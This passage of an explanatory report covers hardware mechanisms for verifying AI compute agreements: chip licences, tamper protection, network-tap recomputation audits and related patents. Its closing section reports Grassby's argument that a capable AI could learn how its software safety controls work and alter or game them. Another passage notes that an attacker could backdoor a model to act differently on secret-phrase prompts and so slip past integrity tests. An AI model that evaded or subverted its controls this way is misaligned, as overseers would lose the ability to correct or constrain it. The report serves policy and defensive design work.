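Most of the mechanisms that are ready to deploy are administrative and need no change to the chips. They suit a government regulating companies on its own territory. A treaty between rivals would rely much more on mechanisms that still need research. Ansari estimates that these would take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy widely. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, in which case a few manufacturers could no longer ensure that every chip included the mechanisms.

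These ratings are again Ansari's own judgement, and one reason for the low rating of attested training is already out of date. Ansari wrote that confidential computing did not yet work across several GPUs, but Asad and Grunseid ran it on eight in their tests, although a frontier training run still needs thousands.

### Should anyone be able to switch chips off?

The case for having chips enforce rules is that punishment sometimes comes too late or doesn't work. A terrorist group may not care about penalties, and a powerful state may be able to ignore them. If a single violation could cause a catastrophe, preventing it is much better than detecting it afterwards. Licences would also make stolen and smuggled chips less valuable, because the chips would eventually stop working.

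The most serious objection is that governments could misuse this power. Whoever issues the licences could shut down a foreign hospital's computers during a trade dispute, or those of a critic at home. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving the United States such leverage. Gomes warns that AI policies designed by rich countries can deepen poorer countries' dependence on foreign infrastructure. Location rules carry a similar risk. If a chip works only after a trusted server confirms its position, the server's owner can disable the chip by withholding that confirmation.

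Supporters reply that several governments could share control. Ansari suggests that requiring a majority or all of them to approve would reduce any one state's power. That is true of approving a new rule or a large training run. But an operating licence lapses unless the governments renew it, so requiring unanimity would let any one of them shut the chips down. With five governments:

| Signatures needed for a licence | Refusals needed to stop the chips |
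|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 |

Requiring one signature protects owners best, but then any of the five governments can license a chip that the others want to stop. Requiring three is a compromise, though three allied governments could still cut off a rival. A baseline ruleset would limit the damage by guaranteeing some uses. But Dalrymple and his co-authors acknowledge that the governments with power over the rules might not agree to limit that power.

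Chips might also shut down by accident. O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alarms could disrupt training even if they are rare for each chip. If each chip's sensor gave one false alarm every 100 years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about two a week. Destroying a chip each time would be hard to justify, but slowing it down until someone had inspected it might be acceptable. With licences, a fault at the issuer could stop many chips at once. Issuing new licences well before the old ones expire would give engineers time to fix the fault, but smuggled chips would keep working for longer.

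Chip makers could lose sales if customers bought competing chips without an off-switch, but supporters argue that the mechanisms could increase sales. IFP, a Washington think tank, published an essay arguing that they would make it feasible to export AI chips much more widely, since sellers could control how buyers used them. O'Gara and colleagues agree that better monitoring could reduce the need for export controls, but think governments would need extremely high confidence in it before lifting existing ones. The commercial case is therefore strongest in countries that the United States doesn't fully trust but still allows to buy chips, where the mechanisms might prevent new restrictions. It is weak for customers who can already buy chips freely.

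Governments could avoid much of this dispute by using flexHEG only to report on chips, with no power to stop them. A middle option is a binding commitment, in which owners lock their own chips into a set of rules for a fixed period and prove this to others. Two rivals could each make the same commitment and renew it before it ran out, without giving anyone else the power to switch off their chips. If one did not renew, the other would have some warning.

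## How far can the hardware itself be trusted?

Current AI chips are trustworthy enough for most cloud customers, and perhaps for a regulator checking companies on its own territory, but not for a government checking a rival. Researchers with physical access to current servers have defeated protections in their trusted execution environments (TEEs). The verifier also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may have to obey the government under inspection. Some researchers therefore want to check AI chips from the outside, with equipment that each side can verify for itself.

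### When the machine's owner is the suspect

A cloud company has much the same interest as its customers in protecting their data. It would lose business if someone stole that data, so it guards its buildings, vets its staff and installs security updates. In AI governance, the suspected attacker is the machine's owner, who can open the servers and refuse any update that would fix a flaw the owner could exploit.

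| | Cloud customer | Domestic regulator | Rival government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the machine? | A company under contract | A company under the regulator's laws | A state, or a company it can direct |
| Who might attack it? | A hacker or dishonest employee | A company avoiding a rule | A state with chip laboratories and spies |
| What else discourages cheating? | Contracts and reputation | Searches, fines and prosecution | Agreed inspections and intelligence work |

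Petrie and Aarne think TEEs may be good enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break them. A state could more easily hide such an effort.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya assumes the worst about both sides. The prover is a government working with all its companies to break the rules. The verifier is another such alliance, which wants to steal the prover's models during the inspection.

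A treaty makes the defender's job easier in one way, because members want to keep any cheating secret. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the expected gain. If a state would gain 10 units of advantage from a violation and lose 100 if exposed, a system that catches more than 10% of violations is enough to deter it. Several imperfect checks can therefore be enough together, since a cheater has to get past all of them every time.

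This reasoning has two weak points. A state can rehearse an attack in private on a copy of the equipment until it works reliably. It can also blame a failed check on a malfunction. Sometimes this will be true, because a cosmic ray can change a bit and make a hash fail. The checks deter nobody if the verifier accepts every excuse, but the agreement will soon collapse if it treats every fault as cheating. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate failed checks, but does not specify a procedure.

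Ansari also argues that imperfect protection is enough if it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for most adversaries and makes cheating by states detectable.

### Three grades of tamper protection

Tamper-resistant hardware is slow and expensive to break into. Tamper-evident hardware shows afterwards that someone has interfered with it. Tamper-responding hardware detects an attempt as it happens and reacts, usually by erasing its keys. These three grades can be combined, and each would require something different of a data-centre GPU.

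| Grade | What a data-centre GPU would need |
|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant | A hardened case, with the security circuits placed close to fragile parts that an intruder would break |
| Tamper-evident | Seals and cameras, plus inspectors who can check a random sample |
| Tamper-responding | Sensors around the chip, a backup battery, a circuit that erases the keys, and a way to let heat out |

Tamper evidence is the easiest safeguard to add to existing data centres, which already have cameras. Inspectors could borrow seals and other techniques from nuclear monitoring. Petrie and Aarne note that people can apparently break some Cold War seals, but doing so unnoticed on a large share of a data centre's chips would be difficult.

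Tamper response is harder to engineer. In one design, a mesh of fine wires surrounds the hardware, and cutting the mesh changes an electrical measurement. A variant derives the secret key from the mesh's electrical properties, so damaging the mesh destroys the key. This variant needs no battery, but reading the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop some attacks.

Cooling complicates both designs. If the enclosure fits between the chip and its cooling plate, it has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If it surrounds the cooling plate too, air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure without giving an intruder a way in.

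The enclosure could hold one chip, a server, a rack or a whole data centre. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they do not have to fit closely around each chip, but an intruder who opens one reaches more GPUs. Repairs are a problem, since opening the enclosure defeats its purpose. If each GPU had a 5% chance of failing in a year, a sealed rack of 72 would have about a 2.5% chance of lasting the year without a failure. The owner could install spares, which would work better in Nvidia's racks, where GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

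Nobody knows how long such an enclosure would withstand attacks by a state. The top-rated security processors from IBM and Private Machines have not been publicly broken, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that FIPS 140-3, the current US government standard for such devices, was not written with state attackers explicitly in mind. The paper also cites estimates from leading firms that protection against such attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

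### Trusting the company that made the chip

Tamper protection guards against the chip's owner, but not against a weakness the manufacturer built in. The verifier has to believe that the chip has no hidden function, and Chinese officials already doubt this of American chips. It also has to trust the manufacturer to keep its signing keys safe and not misuse them under government pressure.

Ansari considers hidden functions a more serious threat than physical attacks. A laboratory has to break into chips one at a time, whereas a hidden function added during design or manufacture could affect a whole production run. The GPU fingerprinting that Tee and Happel propose would not help, because a chip with a hidden function still has a genuine fingerprint.

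*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests two ways to depend less on the manufacturer's keys. The parties could revoke the manufacturer's authority to approve firmware and give it to the verifier. They could also run an approved start-up together in a protected environment and record the measurements, so that neither has to rely on the manufacturer's reference values. Both methods work only if the chip itself behaves as described.

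The industry's record gives little reason to assume that the hardware is secure. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Baker and colleagues say that Nvidia's GPUs lack a processor dedicated solely to security, which the experts they interviewed often recommended. Recent iPhones, however, are much harder to break into than those of the early 2010s. Manufacturers can often fix firmware after a chip leaves the factory, but they cannot fix a flaw in the silicon. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

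Inspecting the finished chip is also difficult. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from an Oxford-led group, says that nobody knows how to image tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers without destroying the chip. A laboratory can remove the layers one by one and photograph each, but nobody can then prove that the next chip off the production line is identical.

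Inspectors could instead examine a random sample of chips, destroying them in the process. If the manufacturer had altered 1% of the chips, inspectors who examined 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, provided they always recognised the alteration. At $30,000 each, those 300 chips would cost $9 million. But if one altered chip among a million were enough to leak secrets from a whole cluster, the same sample would have only a 0.03% chance of including it.

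The examination might also miss the alteration. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which researchers hid a malicious function without adding circuits or changing the layout, making the change nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, citing work suggesting that close inspection of selected layers could reveal some subtle alterations.

### How far open designs help

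Publishing the design of a root of trust lets outsiders look for mistakes and hidden functions. An expert told Baker and colleagues that one hardware-security laboratory did 90% of its attack testing on open designs, because they were easier to study and their makers were more willing to fix problems.

Open-source roots of trust exist, but Baker and colleagues warn that a manufacturer could include one as a decoy while other circuits actually performed its functions.

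Openness helps more when the chip is simple enough to inspect. Laboratories can reliably image single-layer chips with larger features, made with older methods. Such chips are too slow to train AI models but may be fast enough to hold keys or monitor a cable. Rival governments could also supervise their production together in an older factory, which has fewer trade secrets to protect. Another option is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. Its regular structure makes physical irregularities easier to spot, and the buyer can publish the configuration.

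A simple, trustworthy chip beside a GPU cannot verify what happens inside the GPU. FlexHEG addresses this by routing all the GPU's data through the chip, which both sides must then trust. Cankaya doubts that rivals can reach even that level of trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust, and by Cankaya's account they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

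### Checking AI without a chip that both sides trust

Cankaya's alternative does not rely on any report from the AI chips. It has four main parts:

- **Network taps** hash the data entering and leaving a group of AI servers.
- **Recomputation** repeats a random sample of the work to see whether it gives the recorded results.
- **Physical guarding** stops anyone from bypassing the taps or bringing in other equipment. It includes cameras, entry checks, sensors for radio signals and random inspections.
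- **A closed auditing environment** holds the computers that repeat the work, with no connection to the outside except a few tightly controlled links.

Each side trusts only its own computers. The parts both sides have to trust are simple optical ones, such as a splitter that sends the same light down two fibres. An inspector can check a splitter under a microscope because it is made of fused glass and has no circuits that could hide a function.

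#### One request, from the cable to the audit

Suppose a customer asks a model to summarise a contract.

1. The request reaches the servers through a tapped cable, and the summary leaves the same way.
2. The tap hashes all the traffic in groups of packets, without working out which packets belong to the contract.
3. The tap sends the hashes out on an optical fibre, where a splitter gives each side a copy. Before they reach the verifier, the prover's equipment re-sends them with different timing, so that the tap cannot hide stolen data in the timing or the light.
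4. The prover hashes its own copy of the traffic. If the results match, the tap has sent only the agreed hashes.
5. The prover stores the original data with an index showing which hashes belong to which request.
6. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, including those for the contract, and sends its choice into the auditing environment through a one-way link.
7. The prover supplies the data behind those hashes, along with the model and its settings. The prover, the verifier and a third party each have computers in the environment, which check the data against the hashes.
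8. Each party's computers run the model on the contract again and compare the result with the recorded summary. They also check whether the rules allowed this model and this use.
9. If all the computers agree, they release the verdict to both sides. Nobody outside sees the contract or the model.

If the prover cannot produce data that matches the hashes, it fails the audit. If the repeated run gives a different summary, the prover may have lied or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the parties' computers produce different results, no verdict is released from the environment, and the parties investigate.

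Step 8 requires fast processors, which neither side can fully inspect. Cankaya proposes giving the fast processor the contract but not the recorded summary. A small, trusted computer then compares the processor's result with that summary. The processor cannot fake a match because it has no access to the expected answer.

The repeated run must also reproduce the original exactly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the chip processed together, so the prover would have to record these details. Cankaya has demonstrated exact reproduction on a model with four billion parameters, using software not yet optimised for speed.

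#### How many checks are enough

If a fraction $p$ of the records is false and the auditors check $n$ at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95% |

The number of checks does not depend on the size of the data centre, so recomputation takes little compute. But even a small percentage of rule-breaking requests can still matter when the total is large. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answers about 17 billion requests a day, so if 0.1% of those broke the rules, that would be 17 million requests.

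Zero-knowledge proofs are slow, but sampling also makes them more practical because the prover has to prove only a few answers. In an experiment that Cankaya cites, proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter model took 803 seconds on a single GPU. At that rate, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. The auditing environment would then be unnecessary. Cankaya still treats proofs as the backup plan, partly because nobody yet knows how to reproduce a GPU's exact rounding inside a proof.

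#### What it would cost and what nobody has tested

Cankaya's target is for the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, which would be $100 million for a data centre with $10 billion of hardware. Nobody has built the whole system. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration version of the tap to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

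Companies already use network taps to monitor stock exchanges and defence networks, but several parts of the design are new. Nobody has built the tap's traffic-cleaning function, which removes hidden messages from packet headers, directly into an FPGA. Engineers also don't know how much of a data centre's ordinary traffic the auditors could reproduce.

Training is harder to monitor than answering requests, because the chips exchange far more data. A tap on a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The verifier could avoid tapping such links by treating the whole training cluster as one unit and watching only its outside connections. This would not stop a secret training run, as Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge, but it would make the results hard to get out of the cluster.

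The prover might try to send results out by other routes, such as radio signals or fluctuations in the power supply. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to limit these routes to less than a few thousand bits per second, though not to zero. At 1,000 bits per second, sending out a 13-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter would take more than six years, but a page of text would take less than half a minute. The limit would therefore protect against secret training much better than against secret use of a model to answer short, dangerous questions.

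Harack and colleagues propose a similar system, but put the auditing computers in a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. A single site would be easier to guard than many, but the prover would have to send its secrets there. Cankaya prefers an auditing environment inside each of the prover's data centres, which keeps the secrets on site but creates more places where they could leak.

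### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues argue that states should not depend on any single verification method. They draw on existing research and 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent layers of verification. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself if fully developed.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their work | The worst hardware-security problems of the six |
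| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and other sensors show whether the chips did more work than declared | Imprecise measurements |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie convincingly |
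| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications reveal violations | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Chip-based checks give the most detail, because they can record the code and data inside the chip, while the other layers have to infer what it did. They also have the weakest hardware security. The same chip has to do the AI work and report on it, so improving its security may slow it down, delay its release or require replacing chips already in use. By contrast, a verifier can have taps and sensors made by a supplier it trusts, and can replace them without replacing the GPUs.

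Sensor research is at an early stage. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses power measurements from an Nvidia H200 to identify what the chip is doing. The related dataset contains 930 ordinary recordings and 680 adversarial ones, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Baker and colleagues consider this kind of classification useful but too coarse to verify detailed rules, so they would combine sensors with recomputation.

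The three layers that rely on people could be ready soonest and could also reveal attempts to defeat the technical layers. One interviewee with manufacturing experience said that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, and any of them might report it. Large AI projects also involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. Those numbers could fall as AI does more of the work, which would weaken the layers that rely on people.

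Neither taps nor signed records can find an undeclared data centre, which limits any verification system that relies on them. Baker and colleagues propose looking for such sites by tracking chips from the factory onwards, with support from whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. A more drastic option is to require operating licences.

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They think states might design and install off-chip equipment in as little as several months, but new security features in AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power.

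## What have chip companies patented?

Chip companies hold patents on several parts of an attestation system, including a way to add a satellite position to a computer's start-up record and an accelerator that protects a customer's code from the server around it. They have also applied for patents on checking AI models for tampering, but examiners have rejected several of those applications because they resembled earlier work. Most of the filings describe ways to protect a customer's data or a developer's model. Nvidia's location patent is closest to the governance proposals, but its main claim doesn't appear to cover ping-based location verification.

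### Nvidia's location patent

Nvidia applied for US patent 12,158,977, *Remote attestation of device location* (Ramakrishnan, 2024), on 29 October 2021, the year before the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The US patent office granted it on 3 December 2024. The patent's stated purpose is commercial, since an online service may want to serve only devices at an agreed location.

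The method adds a location to measured boot:

1. The device begins measured boot as usual, with a TPM or similar security chip.
2. The boot loader measures the firmware of a GPS receiver, reads the device's coordinates and rounds them.
3. The boot loader extends the register with the rounded coordinates.
4. A remote server requests a quote and compares it with a reference value recorded when the owner registered the device.

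In the earlier example, the approved machine's register held 79 after it had loaded its software. Suppose the machine is in Singapore and appends its latitude, rounded to 01, as a last step. Dividing 7901 by 97 leaves a remainder of 44, which becomes the reference value. If someone moves the machine to Shenzhen, it appends 23 instead and the register ends at 66.

The server can detect only that 66 does not equal 44. A machine that stayed in Singapore but had an altered bootloader would also fail, with a value of 10. To find out whether the location or the software had changed, the server could calculate the result for other locations with the software unchanged. With coordinates rounded to whole degrees, there are only 64,800 squares to try.

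Rounding lets an owner move a server across the room without failing the check, but whole degrees are too coarse for export controls. Singapore and Johor Bahru, just across the strait in Malaysia, both round to 1 degree north and 104 degrees east.

The quote gives the server's position at its last start-up. That position could be out of date, but moving a server normally means unplugging it, so it would have to start up again. Fake satellite signals are a bigger problem. Measuring the receiver's firmware shows that it is running the right code, but that code will still calculate a false position from false signals.

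### What claim 1 covers

The patent *Remote attestation of device location* has 24 claims. Three stand alone, and the others add details to them. Claim 1 covers a device, claim 9 a method and claim 17 stored software, all with much the same elements. The table lists the elements of claim 1 and compares them with an ordinary ping-based check.

| Element of claim 1 | Example in the patent | Ping-based check |
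|---|---|---|
| A positioning circuit | GPS receiver | None |
| A cryptoprocessor | TPM | Usually present, to hold the signing key |
| Measurements of the device's state, including its kernel (the core of the operating system) | Hashes taken during start-up | Not needed for the timing |
| Geographic coordinates obtained from the positioning circuit | Rounded GPS coordinates | None; the landmark calculates a maximum distance |
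| A hash chain representing both the measurements and the coordinates | The series of register updates | None |
| Storage of the hash chain in the cryptoprocessor | A TPM register | None |
| Values that a verifier can use to check both the state and the coordinates | A signed quote | A signed nonce, which contains no coordinates |

An ordinary ping-based system lacks most of these elements, so it appears to fall outside claim 1. This comparison is not a legal opinion. A court would decide what "positioning circuit" means, and it can sometimes find infringement even when a product replaces an element with a near equivalent.

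Small design changes could affect whether the claim covers a chip. In one flexHEG proposal, the chip times the landmarks itself. If such a chip also calculated its coordinates and added them to its start-up measurements, Nvidia could argue that the timing circuit was a positioning circuit. A chip with a GPS receiver might avoid the claim by signing its coordinates separately, with no hash chain joining them to the measurements.

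The dependent claims help show how broad claim 1 is. Claim 5 specifies a GPS receiver, which suggests that claim 1 also covers other kinds of positioning circuit. Claim 7 adds a measurement of the receiver's firmware. Claim 1 does not specifically require that measurement, so it could cover a device that never checks whether someone has tampered with its receiver.

Nvidia's rights under this patent are probably limited to the United States. The patent's number ends in "B1", which means the patent office did not publish the application before granting the patent. Applicants can normally keep an application secret for that long only if they certify that they will not file abroad. The patent should last until about October 2041 if Nvidia pays the renewal fees.

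The patent also says little about what Nvidia sells, since Fleet Intelligence relies on communication times, not satellites.

### Checking whether someone has altered a model

A developer who uploads a model to a cloud company cannot easily tell whether customers receive the same model. Intel has applied to patent a check for this in *Methods and Apparatus to Verify the Integrity of a Model*. A TEE first examines a "security manifest" to decide whether to load the model into memory, then tests whether the model is valid. The Daily Upside's *Intel Patent Could Help Build Security Trust in Enterprise AI*, whose headline calls the application a patent, describes the test as having two phases:

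- **Offline.** Before release, the developer gives the model inputs chosen to "excite" its neurons and stores the outputs.
- **Online.** After release, software in the TEE gives the model the same inputs and compares its outputs with the stored ones. It also tests the model layer by layer.

The choice of inputs matters. Suppose the earlier toy model, with weights 31, 47 and 08, multiplies each of three inputs by the matching weight and adds the results. An attacker changes the middle weight to 48.

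| Test input | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 2 | 47 | 47 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 94 | 95 |

The first input misses the change because it multiplies the middle weight by zero. The second exercises every weight and reveals it.

A hash is a simpler way to check a stored file, and it detects any change. Intel's method tests the model as it runs, so it could catch a change made after the software hashed the file. But an attacker who knows the test inputs could leave the model's behaviour on those inputs intact and alter it on others, such as prompts containing a secret phrase. Testing each layer makes this harder but does not rule it out.

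Shu, Ma and two other IBM researchers obtained a patent on a related idea, *Neural flow attestation*, in November 2024. They record how activity passes through a model's layers for a set of inputs, along with the model's answers. After release, their software compares the running model's activity with the recording. An examiner assessing Intel's application will probably consider whether it differs enough from this work.

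Intel has at least three other filings on checking models:

- Nimmagadda, Vidiyala and Shanmugam (2024), in *Integrity verification of pre-compiled artificial intelligence model blobs using model signatures*, generate a signature from a model's characteristics to check its compiled version. Compiling converts a model into a form suited to a particular chip. Intel owns this patent, which the office granted in September 2024.
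- In an application on attesting an AI model, Intel proposes that a device download training data and the results that a server obtained from them. While offline, the device trains a model on the same data and compares results. If the attestation fails, it discards the model.
- Intel's *Methods and Apparatus to Verify Trained Models in an Edge Environment* combines security scores from two other machines and stops a model from spreading across a network if the total score is too low.

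### Protecting work on an accelerator

Microsoft applied for a patent on an attesting accelerator in October 2018, well before Nvidia introduced confidential computing on its GPUs. Claim 1 of the patent, *Peripheral device* (Volos, Chisnall and colleagues, 2021), covers a device with a security module that creates a trusted execution environment (TEE) and an encryption unit that protects data passing through the untrusted server. The claim also covers an attestation that the customer's code is inside the TEE. The patent's examples include GPUs and AI accelerators.

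The last element matters because an Nvidia GPU's report measures firmware, not the customer's code, so a GPU could support confidential computing and still arguably fall outside claim 1. Claim 20 has no attestation element. It covers a data centre whose accelerators create TEEs and encrypt their traffic, so the patent covers more than claim 1 alone.

Google has applied for a patent on a similar connection. *Secure Collaboration Between Processors And Processing Accelerators In Enclaves* (Savagaonkar and Northup, 2021) describes how to link an accelerator to an enclave, another name for a TEE.

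Nvidia's *Confidential computing using parallel processors with code and data protection* (2023) describes the same general arrangement that Nvidia's products use, in which a virtual machine in a CPU's TEE sends encrypted data to a TEE on the GPU. Claim 1 as published had only three steps: set up a secure channel between the two TEEs, receive data through it, and process the data on the GPU. Anyone using an attested GPU this way could have infringed such a broad claim, but the patent office has repeatedly rejected it.

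Another Nvidia application, *Secure Device Attestation Using Entitlement Tokens*, resembles the operating licences proposed for AI governance. In this design, a server checks a signed report from a chip's root of trust, then issues a token that lets the root of trust take certain actions on the component it protects, such as changing its software or configuring a feature. The server can later request that the root of trust remove the token. A company could use this to sell optional features, and a regulator could use the same steps to control what a chip may do.

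Academic researchers file such applications too. *System and method for executing machine learning model inference* (Ku, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), listed by Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, describes a way to protect a model that its owner sends to someone else's computer. The owner encrypts the model, and a third computer checks whether the public key of the recipient's trusted chip is on a register. The owner sends the model only if the key is there, and the chip then decrypts it. Whoever controls the register can therefore decide which chips may run the model.

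Four of the eleven filings discussed here are granted patents, and the rest were still applications at the dates shown.

| Filing | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's attesting accelerator (Volos and colleagues) | Granted September 2021 |
| Intel's signatures for compiled models (Nimmagadda and colleagues) | Granted September 2024 |
| Recorded neuron activity (Shu and colleagues) | Granted November 2024 |
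| Nvidia's satellite-based location check (Ramakrishnan) | Granted December 2024 |
| Google's link between an enclave and an accelerator (Savagaonkar and Northup) | Application published February 2021 |
| Encrypted models for registered chips (Ku and colleagues) | Application published 2025 |
| Intel's two-phase integrity check | Listed as an application in April 2026 |
| Intel's scores for trained models | Under final rejection in April 2026 |
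| Nvidia's confidential computing on GPUs | Rejected for the third time in January 2026; pending in April |
| Nvidia's entitlement tokens | Mostly rejected in January 2026, but one claim allowable if rewritten; pending in April |
| Intel's repeated training | Final rejection in December 2025; Intel replied in March 2026 |

A "final" rejection does not end an application. The applicant can appeal, or pay for the examiner to consider amended claims.

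### The tests a filing must pass

US examiners apply four main tests:

| Test | What the examiner asks |
|---|---|
| Eligible subject matter | Is this more than an abstract idea or a law of nature? |
| Novelty | Does any single earlier source already contain every element of the claim? |
| Non-obviousness | Would the claim as a whole have been obvious to a specialist who knew the earlier work? |
| Adequate description | Does the filing show that the inventor had this invention, and explain it well enough for a specialist to make and use it? |

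Eligibility is a particular problem for attestation software, because comparing a measurement with a reference value looks like something a person could do. The examiner rejected Intel's application on scoring trained models partly for this reason. Intel argued that nobody can mentally stop a model from spreading across a network, and it cited an August 2025 memo warning examiners not to stretch the "mental process" category. The examiner replied that, read broadly, the claim covered a person deciding whether to share information, and that adding ordinary computer parts did not change this.

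That reading seems strained, since the claim requires the sharing to be prevented, not merely discouraged, but it shows why the wording matters. The examiner of Intel's repeated-training application raised a similar objection and suggested fixing it by adding claim language to explain how the attestation improves the technology. Nvidia's location claim is tied more closely to a machine because it specifies a positioning circuit, a cryptoprocessor and what each does.

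Nvidia amended claim 3 of its confidential-computing application to use the GPU's attestation report as further evidence about the CPU's TEE. The examiner found that the original application described using the CPU and GPU reports together to check the combined system, but not using the GPU's report to check the CPU's part alone. An applicant cannot fix this gap by adding an explanation later, because the filing date protects only what the original application described.

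### How older trusted-computing work limits new claims

The examiner rejected the same Nvidia application in January 2025 and again that July. In October, Nvidia narrowed its broad claim 1 by requiring the virtual machine to verify its own TEE, using an attestation report from the CPU, before the GPU receives any data. The examiner agreed that the documents cited so far did not cover this requirement, but then found another that did.

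According to the January 2026 rejection of Nvidia's patent application *Confidential Computing Using Parallel Processors with Code and Data Protection*, three earlier filings together disclosed every part of the amended claim.

| Part of Nvidia's claim | Earlier filing that contained it |
|---|---|
| An encrypted link between a protected virtual machine and an accelerator | Lal and colleagues |
| A TEE on the accelerator itself | Atamli and colleagues |
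| A virtual machine that checks its own TEE | Lopez Pascual |

The examiner objected that a specialist would have had good reasons to combine the three parts. Giving the accelerator its own TEE avoids weakening the CPU's protection, and a virtual machine that checks its own surroundings does not have to rely on another program. The examiner did not reject the claim for lack of novelty, because no single filing had all three parts.

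The patent office published the second and third filings only after Nvidia had applied. They still count against Nvidia, because US law generally treats an earlier application as prior art from its filing date once the office publishes it. A company can therefore search all the public records before applying and still learn years later that somebody else filed first.

Nvidia may still get a patent by adding more detail to its claims, but each added detail is another element competitors can leave out to avoid infringing. The general idea of extending a CPU's TEE to an accelerator is now too old to patent. The examiner raised the same kind of objection to Nvidia's claims on entitlement tokens, combining an earlier method of registering attested devices with an earlier method of issuing access tokens. Only claim 9 had enough new detail to be allowable, provided that Nvidia rewrites it to stand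 alone.

### What examiners do not test

None of the four tests measures security. An examiner assessing Nvidia's location patent had to check whether anyone had already combined satellite coordinates with boot measurements in this way, but did not have to feed a device false satellite signals or try to extract its key. A method may therefore count as new and non-obvious even if an attacker can easily defeat it. Very secure methods may also be unpatentable because engineers have used them for years.

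EQTY Lab, a company that sells AI governance tools, described its hardware-based "AI notary" as "patent pending," which means only that somebody has applied for a patent. The notary issues certificates using Intel's and Nvidia's TEEs. A buyer would learn more from an independent attack on the system than from its patent status.

### Publishing an idea to keep it free

An inventor who doesn't want a patent can publish the idea so that examiners can cite it against anyone who later tries to patent it. This is called defensive publication. It costs far less than a patent but gives the publisher no right to exclude others. In April 2026, for example, the website Technical Disclosure Commons published *Securing Machine Learning Models During Edge Inference*. It describes an accelerator that decrypts a model using secrets held inside the chip and locks the memory so that the server cannot read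 the weights. A user can also exchange keys directly with the accelerator and send it private data.

Research papers have the same effect, whatever their purpose. Intel's repeated-training application claims priority from May 2020. One of the documents the examiner cited against it was the 2019 paper on DeepAttest, the system that stops unapproved models from running on a device. The examiner matched the paper to the step in which Intel's device discards a model that fails attestation, treating "prevented from running" as effectively the same as "discarded".

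A publication's timing and detail determine which patents it can block. The April 2026 disclosure cannot block the application by Ku and colleagues, which also involves decrypting a model inside a trusted chip, because they filed in June 2024. A vague proposal for "secure AI hardware" would leave room for someone else to patent a specific way of building it, so a useful disclosure describes the working parts and likely variations. *V-GAP* (2026), a draft internet standard, gives such details for a location check in which a machine proves that it is inside an approved area without revealing its coordinates.

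Publication also doesn't remove existing patents. Someone who builds the accelerator described in April 2026 could still infringe Microsoft's 2021 patent, depending on the details of the finished device.

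## What do independent inventors' governance architectures propose?

Independent inventors have proposed protected hardware that would monitor an AI system, sign records of its condition or block its actions. Three such architectures appeared online in 2025 and 2026: AIEP by Neil Grassby, the Auburn Governance Stack by Ryan Fields, and an "authority plane" that is probably the work of Sangam Das, an inventor in India. Grassby gives a UK patent application number, Fields uses the label "Auburn Patent Family", and Das has published international patent applications. None of these is a granted patent. Some of the software exists, but AIEP's chip does not, and Das has not tested the authority plane with real hardware attestation.

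### The case for isolated hardware

In *Governing Intelligence at the Hardware Layer*, Grassby (2026) starts from the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) and similar hardware, which engineers introduced to put security checks out of malware's reach. Grassby argues that AI needs the same move to hardware because its safety training, filters and monitoring all run as software. A capable enough AI could work out how these controls operate, then alter them or learn to satisfy them while pursuing something else. But it could not rewrite rules in a chip it has no access to, so Grassby concludes that this protection "does not degrade as AI capability increases".

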